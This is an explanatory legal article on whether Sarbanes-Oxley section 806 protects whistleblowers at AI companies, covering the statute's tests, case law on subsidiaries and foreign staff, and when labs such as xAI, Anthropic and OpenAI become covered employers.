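# Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower protection for employees of AI companies

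## What section 806 does and why Congress passed it

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US federal law, prohibits public companies and firms that work for them from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud or breaches of securities rules. Congress passed it in response to accounting fraud after the energy company Enron collapsed. The section doesn't mention technology, but it matters to employees of AI companies because Congress has written no whistleblower law for the tech industry, and section 806 is one of the few federal laws that might cover them.

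### Dismissal at will, and the exceptions

Every US state except Montana presumes that employment is "at will". Either side may end the job at any time, for any legal reason or for none, as the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) explains in *The At-Will Presumption*. Most other countries let employers dismiss people only for cause. So an American worker who is dismissed unfairly has to find a law that makes the employer's reason illegal.

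No federal law protects all whistleblowers. The federal government's *Termination guidance for employers* includes retaliation for reporting illegal or unsafe workplace practices among its examples of illegal reasons for firing someone, along with race, sex and disability. But the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers only when a specific statute covers their case. The Federal Railroad Safety Act covers railroad workers, the Food Safety Modernization Act covers people who pack and process food, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers employees in general if they complain to the government about hazards at work. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) has separate entries for laws on asbestos in schools, money laundering and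 antitrust crimes.

State law fills some of the gaps. California, where most developers of the largest AI models have their headquarters, protects employees who report a violation of any law, either to the government or inside the company. But state laws differ, and employees in other states may have much less protection.

Tech employees have no federal whistleblower statute of their own. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, refers them to the Occupational Safety and Health Act and to Sarbanes-Oxley "where appropriate". In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg say Sarbanes-Oxley may protect staff of listed companies with AI products, provided the report concerns securities fraud, shareholder fraud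 or a breach of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a whistleblower bill for AI workers in May 2025, but it had not become law when they wrote in January 2026.

### What happened at Enron

Enron began in 1985 as a Houston pipeline company and grew into a trader of electricity and other commodities. It used thousands of off-the-books entities to overstate its profits and hide its debts, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002). On October 16, 2001, the company announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. On November 8, it admitted that it had overstated four years of earnings by $586 million. Less than a month later, it filed for bankruptcy, the largest corporate filing in US history at the time. Its shares, which had traded near $90, fell below $1.

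In late August 2001 a senior Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, tried to report accounting irregularities at the top of the company. Enron then asked its outside lawyers about the risks of dismissing employees who make such reports. They replied by e-mail that "Texas law does not currently protect corporate whistleblowers", and the committee conceded that this advice was accurate. Watkins went to the authorities only after she received a subpoena. By then staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had shredded tons of documents, according to a federal indictment of the firm.

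The committee had also collected cases from the newspapers. A risk manager at Enron had warned about the partnerships since 1999; he said that the company cut off his access to financial information, and he later resigned. Andersen apparently took a partner off the Enron account after he expressed doubts about the firm's financial practices. A financial adviser at the brokerage UBS Paine Webber said that it fired him for telling clients to sell Enron stock. None of these accounts had been through a trial when the committee wrote, and it hedged most of them with "apparently" or "alleges". The last two men worked for outside firms, and the courts took another twelve years to settle whether the law protected people like them.

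The committee called the pattern a "corporate code of silence". Its main argument for a new law was that, in a complicated fraud, insiders are often the only witnesses who can testify to who knew what, and when. Federal law already protected many government employees who reported wrongdoing, but employees of listed companies had to rely on state laws, which varied. An employee in Texas could lose their job for a report that would have been protected if a colleague at the same company had made it in another state.

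Senator Patrick Leahy had introduced the bill in March 2002. The committee approved it unanimously in April, Congress made it part of the larger Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July, and President George W. Bush signed the Act on July 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability*. In *Legislative History of Title VIII of HR 2673* (2002), an explanation he placed in the Congressional Record, Leahy described the whistleblower section as "a national floor" that leaves state law in place.

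### The statute as five questions

The core of section 806 is one very long sentence, now at section 1514A of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It is easier to follow when split into five questions, and the law protects an employee only if the answer to all five is yes.

1. Is the employer covered? The ban applies to a company that has registered its shares or other securities under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act, or one that must file reports under section 15(d) of that Act. In practice these are companies that have listed their shares or otherwise sold securities to the public. The ban also binds credit rating agencies that the SEC recognises, and "any officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of a covered company. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* as the U.S. Congress passed it (2002) did not mention subsidiaries. Congress added them in 2010, if the parent includes their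 accounts in its own.

2. Is the worker "an employee"? Section 1514A contains no definition. The Labor Department's regulations count present and former workers, job applicants, and anyone whose employment a covered employer could affect. The Supreme Court held in 2014, in the case that SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* documents, that employees of a public company's private contractors can also qualify.

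3. Was the report about a listed violation? The employee must report conduct that he or she "reasonably believes constitutes a violation" of one of six things: the federal statutes on mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and securities fraud, "any rule or regulation" of the SEC, or any federal law "relating to fraud against shareholders".

4. Did the report go to a listed recipient? Congress named a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, and "a person with supervisory authority over the employee". A colleague also counts if that person has authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate misconduct", which would normally include a compliance officer or an in-house investigator.

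5. Did the report contribute to the retaliation? The employer may not "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, harass" or otherwise discriminate against an employee "because of any lawful act" of reporting. The word "because" turns out to be less demanding than it looks. The report must have been a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision, and the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that the employee need not prove "retaliatory intent", as SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* summarises the ruling.

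A separate clause protects people who file, testify or assist in a legal proceeding about any of the same violations. It has no list of recipients, so the fourth question does not apply to them.

OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2018) divides the text into more questions. Its worksheet has ten items, and an investigator who finds for the employee must have answered yes to the first nine and no to the last. The extra items include whether the employee filed the complaint on time and whether the employer knew or suspected that there had been a report. They matter a good deal in a real case, but they mostly concern proof of the fifth question.

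### Who handles a complaint

Congress gave these cases to the Secretary of Labor and borrowed the procedure from an existing law for aviation whistleblowers. Under OSHA's (2015) final rule, several offices handle a complaint in turn.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, receives and investigates the complaint and can order the employer to reinstate the employee. If either side objects, an administrative law judge in the same department hears the case afresh. The Administrative Review Board hears appeals from those judges on behalf of the Secretary of Labor, and its decisions are the official source for the Secretary's interpretation of the statute. Federal courts of appeals review the department's final decision. If the department has not finished within 180 days, a federal district court can take over the whole case, with a jury if either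 side wants one.

The SEC helps with section 806 complaints but does not decide them. It writes many of the rules that an employee might report a company for breaking, and it answers OSHA's technical questions, such as whether a company has to file reports under section 15(d). OSHA has to judge whether the employee reasonably suspected a securities violation, which is a little odd for a workplace safety agency. Its guide tells investigators to treat the SEC as a source of help but make the decision themselves.

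### An easy case

Suppose an accountant works at a company listed on a US stock exchange. In late December she sees that the finance team has recorded $20 million of revenue from a contract the customer has not signed. She emails her manager that the company is counting money it hasn't earned. The manager forwards the email to the chief financial officer, who replies that the accountant is "not a team player" and fires her two weeks later.

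The company has securities registered under section 12, so it is a covered employer. She is on its payroll, so she is an employee. She can be protected even though checking revenue was her job. OSHA's guide explicitly says that accountants, auditors and in-house lawyers can have protection for problems they find during their ordinary duties.

Her e-mail also concerns at least one violation covered by section 806, and probably several. SEC rules require listed companies to follow standard accounting principles and forbid false entries in their books. If managers inflated the revenue to deceive investors, that could also be securities fraud. She did not have to cite these rules or even know them, but she did have to reasonably believe that the conduct broke one of the laws section 806 covers. This means that she actually believed it, and that a reasonable person with her training and experience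 could have believed it too. The law still protects her if she made an honest and reasonable mistake, for example if the customer had signed the contract and it was in a file she had never seen.

The manager supervised her, so on the day she sent the e-mail, she reported to a recipient listed in section 806. She did not need to go to the government first.

The remaining question is whether her e-mail led to the dismissal. OSHA tells its investigators to look for close timing and for hostility towards the report. Here, the dismissal came two weeks after the e-mail, and a written insult is evidence of hostility. The company could still win, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for example because it had already decided to close her office. Otherwise, she can get her job back, with back pay and legal costs.

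### Where AI workers run into difficulty

The fifth question is nearly the same for an employee of an AI company as for the accountant, because proof of retaliation looks much the same whether the report was about revenue or a language model. The other four questions need more careful analysis for the AI employee.

Whether section 806 covers an employer depends on the company and the date, since some leading AI developers have listed their shares and others remain private. An employee of a private developer could send the same e-mail as the accountant and have no claim unless the employer was covered in another way, such as through a listed parent or work for a public company. Permanent staff usually clearly count as employees. The status of people who test or label data for AI models through an outside firm is less clear, and that of self-employed workers is harder still to determine.

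An employee can meet section 806's recipient requirement by reporting to their own manager. Journalists, outside researchers and social media readers are not on the list of recipients, though they may be the people an AI worker most wants to tell about a public safety concern. Going public carries a further risk because section 806 covers only lawful acts. In the Congressional Record, Leahy gave "the improper public disclosure of trade secret information" as an example of something it would not protect, and much of what AI developers know about their own models is a trade secret.

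The hardest question is whether section 806 covers what the employee reports. The Institute for Law & AI imagines an employee whose tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and the employee wants to warn the government. The institute uses this example to show a gap in California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of any violation of law but not reports of dangers that break no law. Section 806 is narrower still, because the violation must be one of the six on its list, and releasing a dangerous model is not in itself one of them. The answer could change if the company had told its investors that the model was safe. The employee could then report a false statement to shareholders along with the danger, which is much closer to what the accountant did.

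## Which public companies and subsidiaries are covered

Section 806 covers Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon because all four have shares listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. But many AI researchers work for a subsidiary, for a lab that a public company partly owns, or in an office outside the United States, and coverage differs for each of these groups.

### The four large companies

Companies that list shares on a US exchange pass the section 12 test, and the front page of their annual report, Form 10-K, shows the registration. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists its common stock and two issues of notes (a kind of bond) as registered under section 12(b), and any one of these would be enough. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon pass the test through their Nasdaq shares.

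The test concerns the whole company, so it makes no difference what the employee's occupation is or whether they work on advertising, warehouses or language models. The current text of the statute (govinfo, *Title 18*) protects "an employee" from retaliation without listing occupations. The people who brought the best-known cases on which employers and workplaces section 806 covers were the manager of a fire-safety branch, a country manager for a maker of medical equipment, a bank's lawyer and a project manager for college bookstore software. Some of them lost, but none lost because of their occupation.

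Section 806 covers a research engineer at Google as fully as an accountant in Alphabet's finance department. The engineer may have more trouble showing that a report concerned a securities violation, since accountants come across false revenue figures more often, but that difficulty concerns the report's content and doesn't affect whether the engineer is covered. An engineer may also be better placed than an accountant to recognise a false claim the company publishes about a model.

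### What Congress added in 2010

Large companies usually consist of many legally separate companies, and the one that employs a worker may never have sold shares to the public. The Act, as the U.S. Congress passed it in 2002, named public companies and their officers, contractors and agents, but not their subsidiaries. Employers used this omission to fight complaints from subsidiaries' employees. The subsidiary could argue that it was not a public company, and the parent could argue that it had not dismissed anyone.

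Congress closed the gap with section 929A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis. The amendment, which took effect on July 22, 2010, extended the ban to any "subsidiary or affiliate" whose financial information appears in the public company's consolidated statements. The Senate report on the bill said the change would remove a defence that employers were raising in a substantial number of cases.

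Consolidated statements present a group of companies as if it were one business. The parent adds together the revenue, costs, assets and debts of every company in the group and leaves out sales and loans between them. SEC rules generally require a parent to consolidate any company in which it owns a majority of the voting shares, and generally forbid it to consolidate any other. Employees can therefore usually find out whether the law covers their employer by checking who owns it.

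Before the amendment, the Labor Department's judges disagreed about whether the law covered subsidiaries of public companies. In January 2004 one of them, in *Morefield v. Exelon Services*, treated subsidiaries as an integral part of the public company. In December another rejected a claim because the subsidiary had not acted as its parent's agent in the employment decision. In 2005 a third held that the law did not cover companies without listed shares. The department's Administrative Review Board tried to settle the matter in 2006 by holding that a subsidiary was liable if it had acted as its parent's agent in the decision the employee complained about. Employees found this hard to prove, because a parent that leaves hiring and firing to its subsidiaries can truthfully say that nobody acted on its behalf. The department's judges and the federal district courts remained divided.

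### Johnson v. Siemens

The Administrative Review Board settled the question for the Labor Department in *Johnson v. Siemens Building Technologies* (2011). Carri Johnson managed a fire-safety branch office in Roseville, Minnesota, for Siemens Building Technologies. The company was owned by Siemens Corporation, itself owned by Siemens AG, a German company subject to SEC reporting rules. According to the decision, Johnson alleged that the branch misstated its income and invented "phantom jobs" to inflate its earnings, and that a supervisor offered to withdraw a bad performance review if she stopped reporting. The company dismissed her in March 2004, three days after she took her concerns to a team reviewing the branch. It said she had failed to meet minimum standards for the job.

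A judge heard nine days of evidence in 2006 and then dismissed the case without deciding whether the company had retaliated. Johnson's claim failed the agency test because she had complained only to people at the subsidiary, and the judge found no sign that anyone at Siemens AG knew of her concerns or took part in firing her.

On appeal, the Board asked for outside views because it saw that the answer would affect many other employers. One of its questions, reproduced in the employment law blog Jottings By An Employer's Lawyer (2010), was whether the parent's level of ownership mattered. The SEC, the Chamber of Commerce, the AFL-CIO union federation and several employers sent briefs. Congress then passed section 929A while the appeal was pending, so the Board also had to decide whether the new wording applied to a dismissal from 2004.

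The Board held that the amendment applied to earlier cases because it clarified the 2002 law and did not change it. The Board relied on the Senate report, the long disagreement among judges, and its own view that the word "company" in the 2002 text could reasonably include consolidated subsidiaries. It added that it would have reached the same result without the amendment.

The SEC made the most persuasive argument for covering subsidiaries. If section 806 left them out, an employee's protection would depend on whether the parent had organised the business as an internal division or a separate company, even though the employee's report would matter equally to investors either way. The SEC also pointed out that misstatements about sales and inventory are likely to begin where the sales staff and inventory are, often in a subsidiary. And since the 2002 text already covered contractors, over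 whom a public company has less control, it would be strange to leave out the company's own subsidiaries.

The employers' side quoted Senator Paul Sarbanes, who told the Senate that the Act "applies exclusively to public companies". The Board thought he meant to exempt private businesses with no connection to a public company. That reading is plausible because Enron had hidden its debts in the kind of subsidiary and partnership that a narrow rule would have exempted.

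The Board held that section 806 covers consolidated subsidiaries "at a minimum", but it did not award Johnson anything. The record suggested but did not prove that Siemens AG included her employer in its consolidated financial statements, so the Board sent the case back to a judge to decide that question, seven years after her dismissal.

### Google DeepMind and other subsidiaries

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, grew out of a London company that Google bought in 2014. Because Alphabet owns all of it, its accounts are part of Alphabet's. A DeepMind researcher in California therefore has a covered employer whether the employment contract names Google or a separate DeepMind company. The researcher doesn't have to show that Alphabet's executives knew about the report or approved the dismissal, which is the point on which Johnson lost at her first hearing.

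The same applies to other AI teams inside large corporate groups. Microsoft, for example, includes revenue from LinkedIn and GitHub in its own results, so their employees are covered.

A subsidiary's employees gain this protection when the parent company starts including the subsidiary's accounts in its own. Microsoft has included Activision Blizzard's results since it completed its purchase of the game developer on October 13, 2023. Activision was already a public company, so its staff probably noticed no difference. But when a public company buys a private AI start-up, the start-up's employees become covered on the day the buyer takes control, not when the deal is announced some months earlier. Some public technology companies have instead hired a start-up's leading researchers and licensed its models without buying the company. The researchers who move are then covered as employees of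 a public company, but the colleagues who stay are not, unless the start-up is covered for some other reason.

### A large stake without control

OpenAI is the most important test of where the 2010 amendment's coverage stops. According to Game Industry Library (2026), which summarises Microsoft's quarterly accounts, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, counted as if all investors had converted their holdings into ordinary shares, and had paid in $11.7 billion of a promised $13 billion by the end of 2025. Few private companies have received more money from a public company. But Microsoft owns far less than a majority of OpenAI and does not include it in its consolidated financial statements.

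It uses the equity method instead. Accountants use this method when an investor has significant influence over a company but doesn't control it. They usually presume that influence for stakes between 20% and 50%. The investor records the stake as a single asset. Each year it adds its share of the other company's profit to the asset's value, or subtracts its share of the loss, and reports the same amount in its own income.

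Suppose an investor owns 27% of a lab that takes in $20 billion in a year and spends $30 billion. The lab has lost $10 billion, so the investor reports a loss of $2.7 billion on one line. The lab's revenue, salaries, computers and debts do not appear in the investor's accounts. If it controlled the lab and consolidated it, the investor would add the full $20 billion to its revenue and the full $30 billion to its costs, then adjust for the other owners' share of the loss.

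Microsoft's investments in OpenAI produced a net loss of $4.8 billion in the year to June 2025 and a net gain of $6.5 billion in the year to June 2026. The gain came mostly from OpenAI's reorganisation of its ownership, which reduced Microsoft's percentage stake but made the stake more valuable. Accountants call this increase a dilution gain. Microsoft reports these amounts under "other income", and they are most of what an investor can learn about OpenAI's finances from Microsoft's income statement.

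An OpenAI employee could reasonably argue that this makes OpenAI an "affiliate whose financial information is included" in Microsoft's consolidated statements. Congress wrote "subsidiary or affiliate", and courts normally assume that each word in a statute adds something. OpenAI's losses also appear in Microsoft's consolidated income statement, though only as one number. If OpenAI misstated its results, Microsoft's shareholders would see a false figure, and OpenAI's employees would be the people most likely to know. The SEC's reasoning in Johnson's case was very similar.

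The old *Morefield* decision also supports coverage. *Brief of Gereon Merten as Amicus Curiae*, an outsider's submission in Johnson's appeal, quotes its description of subsidiaries of a public company that "contribute information, directly or indirectly, to its financial reports". An equity-method lab contributes information indirectly, but the judge in *Morefield* was writing about subsidiaries, and OpenAI isn't one.

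The case against treating equity-method companies as affiliates is stronger, mainly because SEC rules elsewhere in securities law generally define an affiliate as a company that controls another, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. Investors use the equity method for companies they don't control, so those companies would usually fall outside that definition. Under this reading, "affiliate" still covers more than "subsidiary" does, including sister companies with the same parent and businesses that a public company controls by contract without owning most of the shares.

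The phrase about consolidated statements also suggests that coverage depends on control. The Administrative Review Board described consolidation as presenting a parent and its subsidiaries as a single economic entity, and it relied on the SEC rule that ties consolidation to majority ownership. No one considers Microsoft and OpenAI a single economic entity. If it were enough for a public company to report its share of another company's profits on one line, section 806 would cover every private company in which a public company held a substantial minority stake. Nothing in the Senate report's short explanation suggests that Congress wanted this, though it might have.

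A court would therefore probably reject the affiliate argument for OpenAI. The argument still has some chance because the Board's words "at a minimum" left room for section 806 to reach beyond consolidated subsidiaries, and the Board's case didn't involve a minority stake. The appeals court decisions on staff abroad, discussed below, don't resolve the point. An OpenAI employee would do better to look first at another route, such as OpenAI's work as a supplier to public companies. The agency test from 2006 might also apply, but only if OpenAI had acted for Microsoft when it dismissed the employee, which would be unusual.

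Anthropic raised the same problem until it listed in November 2026. Amazon and Google had both invested billions of dollars in it, but each held only a minority stake, which under the SEC's general rule does not lead to consolidation. An employee's ability to use the affiliate argument would depend on how each investor accounted for its stake. An investor without significant influence does not use the equity method, but records the stake at market value, or at cost with adjustments when new investors pay a different price. The lab's profit or loss then never enters the investor's accounts, so it is hard to say that those accounts include the lab's financial information.

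Anthropic's employees no longer need the argument to challenge anything the company does to them now. It could still matter to someone dismissed in, say, September 2026, who would have 180 days, until March 2027, to file a complaint.

### Staff outside the United States

Alphabet's consolidated accounts include DeepMind's offices in both London and California, but consolidation does not help employees who work abroad. Federal appeals courts have refused to apply section 806 to people who work in other countries for foreign subsidiaries.

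The first of these rulings, Judge Levin Campbell's opinion in *Ruben Carnero v. Boston Scientific Corporation* (2006), concerned an Argentine citizen who managed operations in Latin America for the medical equipment maker. Carnero joined the company's Argentine subsidiary in 1997. His contract, which was subject to Argentine law, specified a workplace in Buenos Aires and payment in pesos. In 2001 he also took charge of the Brazilian subsidiary. He told supervisors at the US parent that the Latin American subsidiaries were inflating their sales figures, and he said both subsidiaries dismissed him for it. He often travelled to Massachusetts to meet those supervisors, and he argued that they had in fact directed his work throughout.

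The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, was willing to assume that Carnero was an employee of the US parent, but still ruled against him. American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and section 806 doesn't mention other countries. Another section of the Act makes it a crime to retaliate against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence, and Congress expressly applied that section abroad. The court concluded that Congress knew how to extend a whistleblower law overseas and had not done so in section 806.

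Campbell also listed practical difficulties. The Labor Department has 60 days to investigate a complaint, and Congress gave it no powers or staff to investigate in other countries. The rules on which federal court can hear an appeal are written for violations that took place in the United States or employees who lived there. Carnero wanted his job back, which would have required an American court to order an Argentine company to re-employ an Argentine worker.

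Carnero's case came before the 2010 amendment, so it did not settle whether extending coverage to subsidiaries had also extended it to their foreign staff. Christopher Garvey's case settled that question. Garvey was a US citizen and a lawyer for the bank Morgan Stanley, first in Tokyo and from 2011 in Hong Kong. He reported suspected insider trading and market manipulation to his superiors in New York and flew there to help with the internal investigation. He resigned in February 2016 after a pay cut and, he said, a blunt recommendation to look for another job.

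In *Christopher Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that section 806 did not protect Garvey, who worked only in Asia under a contract subject to Hong Kong law. Garvey had closer ties to the United States than Carnero. He said that executives there had directed the retaliation and that the misconduct affected American markets. He argued that section 806 was meant to prevent fraud on US investors, so a fraud affecting them made the case domestic. Judge Harry Edwards, writing for the court, held that the section regulates employment, so whether a case is domestic depends on where the employee works and what the employment contract provides. The court also noted that Congress did not mention subsidiaries' employees abroad when it added subsidiaries in 2010, although the same Act expressly let the SEC bring certain fraud cases over conduct overseas.

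The most relevant ruling for AI companies may be a later one about a remote worker. Tayo Daramola lived and worked in Montreal for Oracle Canada, a subsidiary of the American software company Oracle. He had American supervisors, worked on projects for colleges in Texas, Utah and Washington, and logged in to Oracle's computers in the United States to do his work. He came to believe that Oracle was selling the colleges software it couldn't deliver, and he reported this to Oracle's main US subsidiary and to the SEC. In *Tayo E. Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc*, decided in 2024, the Ninth Circuit found that his Canadian connections outweighed these American ones. He was a Canadian living in Canada, with a Canadian employer and a contract under Canadian law. The court also rejected his argument, made under a related whistleblower law, that using servers in California made his work domestic.

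The Ninth Circuit covers California and Washington State, where Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters. A researcher in London or Toronto who trains models on American computers and is in daily contact with American colleagues is in much the same position as Daramola.

The Administrative Review Board's own rule is simpler. In *Hu v. PTC* (2019), the Board held that the key factor is the employee's "permanent or principal worksite". According to the law firm Proskauer, the dismissed employee worked entirely in China and had reported misconduct in the US parent's financial statements. The Board added, in a passage quoted in a later Proskauer note, that neither a decision made in the United States nor the misconduct's effect on American securities markets makes a dismissal abroad domestic.

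Under these rulings, a DeepMind researcher who works in London for a British company, under a contract governed by English law, almost certainly has no claim under section 806, even if the researcher had discovered a false statement in Alphabet's SEC filings and a manager in California had ordered the dismissal. The researcher would have to rely on Britain's own whistleblower law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds that Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* agrees that the decision in Garvey's case carefully follows the Supreme Court's method, but says that it reveals a gap in the protection of whistleblowers at American firms with operations abroad. The gap is awkward for investors in Alphabet, because much of what they would want to know about its AI research is known to people in London.

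By contrast, section 806 can protect American employees of a foreign company that lists shares in the United States, because such a company counts as a public company under that section. This includes staff at its US research offices. Johnson worked in Minnesota for a group with a German parent, and nobody suggested that this put her outside the law.

The decided cases don't settle several arrangements that are common at AI companies, such as temporary postings abroad. Campbell expressly left open whether the Act protects an employee based in the United States who suffers retaliation during an assignment abroad. The Board's test would favour a Californian engineer who spends three months in the London office, because the engineer's permanent workplace is still in California.

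The result is harder to predict when only the workplace or only the contract is foreign. Carnero, Garvey and Daramola all had a foreign workplace, a foreign employer and a contract under foreign law. For an engineer whom Google hired in California under a Californian contract, and who now works from Toronto, only the workplace is foreign. The Board's emphasis on the workplace would count against the engineer. The appeals courts also gave weight to the contract, so they might decide the case differently.

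The D.C. Circuit also left open the possibility that section 806 could apply despite a foreign workplace. Edwards wrote that an employee's relationship with the American parent might be "so intertwined" that the section would cover them, but he gave no example and said only that Garvey's case did not qualify. An AI researcher who splits the year evenly between London and California, in a team that reports to California, could reasonably try this argument. Frequent visits to American supervisors did not help Carnero, though, so the researcher would probably need to show that a substantial part of the job was done in the United States.

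## Private AI labs and the date on which they become covered

A lab that has no public parent must itself meet one of section 806's two employer tests. Until it does, its employees have no claim against it as a public company, however large or important it is. Most labs first meet a test on the day the SEC declares their registration statement effective, which for Anthropic was November 18, 2026. The SEC has not yet declared one effective for OpenAI.

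### Why size and importance make no difference

Section 1514A of the U.S. Code has no threshold for revenue, staff or market value, so a listed company with thirty employees is a covered employer. OpenAI is still a private lab, although in November 2026 it was negotiating a funding round that could value it at more than $1.4 trillion, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. Very few listed companies are worth that much.

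Judges have applied the two tests literally. *2009 Midwinter Meeting Report*, a review for the American Bar Association by Lechner, Zuckerman and colleagues (2009), describes the employer requirement as "strictly construed". The U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* collects the cases, including one about the American Medical Association, a not-for-profit that had filed documents with the SEC about its retirement plan. An employee argued that those filings, among other things, brought the association under section 806, but the Administrative Review Board disagreed in 2009.

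In a 2005 case, an employee of a charter school argued that its donors were much like shareholders. The judge saw no sign that Congress meant to cover a private organisation just because donors or public companies gave it money. Several AI labs have received billions of dollars from public companies, and the same reasoning would weigh against covering their employees. However, the ruling came from an administrative law judge and doesn't bind the courts.

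The employee also has to prove that the employer is covered. In *Field v. BKD* (2011), an accounting firm produced documents showing that it had no registered securities and no duty to file reports. The complainant had no evidence to the contrary and lost without a hearing on whether anyone had retaliated. In 2010, Senators Leahy and Grassley complained that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 section 806 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026).

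### Three ways to become a public company

Private AI labs most commonly become covered by listing their shares. A company must register its securities under section 12(b) of the Securities Exchange Act before they can trade on a US exchange, according to an SEC notice on govinfo. A foreign listing does not trigger section 12(b), so a lab that listed only in Paris or Hong Kong would generally stay outside section 806.

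A company that has not listed its shares must still register if it has too many shareholders. Section 12(g) applies to a company with more than $10 million in assets if a class of its shares is "held of record" by at least 2,000 people, or by at least 500 people who are not accredited investors. Congress set these limits in the JOBS Act of 2012, replacing a limit of 500 holders of any kind, and the SEC later adopted matching rules.

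A holder of record is a person or organisation listed as an owner in the company's share register. Accredited investors are mainly institutions and wealthy people, such as those with an income above $200,000 or more than $1 million in assets besides their home. The company counts its holders on the last day of its financial year and, under the SEC rule that FindLaw reproduces, must judge then whether each one is accredited. An investor who was rich when buying the shares but has since lost the money therefore counts as non-accredited.

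The JOBS Act also removed most employees from the count. A company can leave out people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan if the shares were exempt from registration when the company issued them, as private companies' shares usually are. A separate SEC exemption lets private companies grant stock options to any number of employees without registering the options.

Suppose a private lab has $40 billion in assets and 7,150 shareholders at the end of December. The shareholders are 6,500 current and former employees who received their shares as pay, 420 investment funds and companies, 180 wealthy individuals, and 50 friends and relatives of the founders who aren't accredited investors. The lab has 4,000 times the assets that section 12(g) requires. But the employees are not counted, which leaves 420 + 180 + 50 = 650 holders against a limit of 2,000, and 50 non-accredited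 holders against a limit of 500. The lab therefore has no duty to register.

Suppose instead that some of those employees had sold shares during the year to 1,400 individuals. The buyers did not receive the shares as pay, so they count, and the total rises to 2,050. The lab has 120 days from the end of its financial year, until the end of April, to file for registration. Registration takes effect 60 days after filing unless the SEC allows less, so the lab might not become a covered employer until the end of June. If the 1,400 buyers had pooled their money in one fund, the share register would list only one new holder, and the total would be 651. The lab would have to count the people behind the fund only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the fund's main purpose was to get round the limit.

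Private companies can usually block or restrict sales of their shares, so a lab's management has a good deal of control over whether it reaches 2,000 holders. If a lab reached that limit and unlawfully failed to register, its employees' protection would be uncertain, because section 806 refers to securities "registered" under section 12. The employees would have to argue that a company cannot avoid section 806 by unlawfully failing to register.

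The third route is section 15(d), which requires a company to file regular reports once a registration statement for a public sale of its securities becomes effective. It matters most for companies that sell bonds to the public without listing shares. The duty lapses automatically if, at the start of a later financial year, the securities have fewer than 300 holders of record.

Judges apply this test strictly. The food company New World Pasta registered a public offering of debt in 1999, and its duty to report later lapsed. It kept filing some reports because its agreement with its lenders required them. In *Flake v. New World Pasta*, a judge in 2003 and the Board in 2004 held that section 806 did not cover the company, since securities law no longer required the reports. A private lab that voluntarily published audited accounts, or promised its investors to report like a public company,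 would be in the same position.

In an ordinary initial public offering, the section 15(d) duty and the section 12(b) registration normally begin together when the registration statement becomes effective, often the day before trading starts.

None of this changed in 2026, although the SEC proposed other changes to the rules for public companies. In May it proposed to let most of them use lighter disclosure requirements, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026). Taft's *SEC Proposes New Rules on Public Company Registration and Reporting* describes another proposal that would make registered share sales easier, partly by overriding state registration requirements. The section 12(g) limits are set by statute, and neither proposal concerns them. Still, cheaper listings might bring more AI labs under section 806, but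 lighter disclosure rules would leave employees with fewer possible breaches to report.

### Where the leading labs stood in December 2026

xAI became covered through its parent, SpaceX. According to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), its registration statement became effective on June 11, 2026 and its shares began trading the next day. Gioino (2026) described the new listing as Elon Musk's "rocket, satellite, and AI empire". Because xAI is a SpaceX subsidiary, its US employees have had a covered employer since June 11.

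Anthropic took almost six months to go from its first filing to its listing. It filed confidentially on June 1, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026). On October 26, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had publicly filed a registration statement, with the standard warning that the statement had "not yet become effective". The statement became effective on November 18, according to Anthropic's pricing announcement (2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day, as Anthropic had expected. An employee dismissed on November 17 could therefore have very different rights from one dismissed on November 18.

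OpenAI is still a private lab. On June 8, 2026, it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, but said that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (*Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC*, OpenAI, 2026). In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (*OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, Dina, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference on November 4 that he expected the company to be ready in 2027. OpenAI was still preparing on December 4 (*OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore, 2026).

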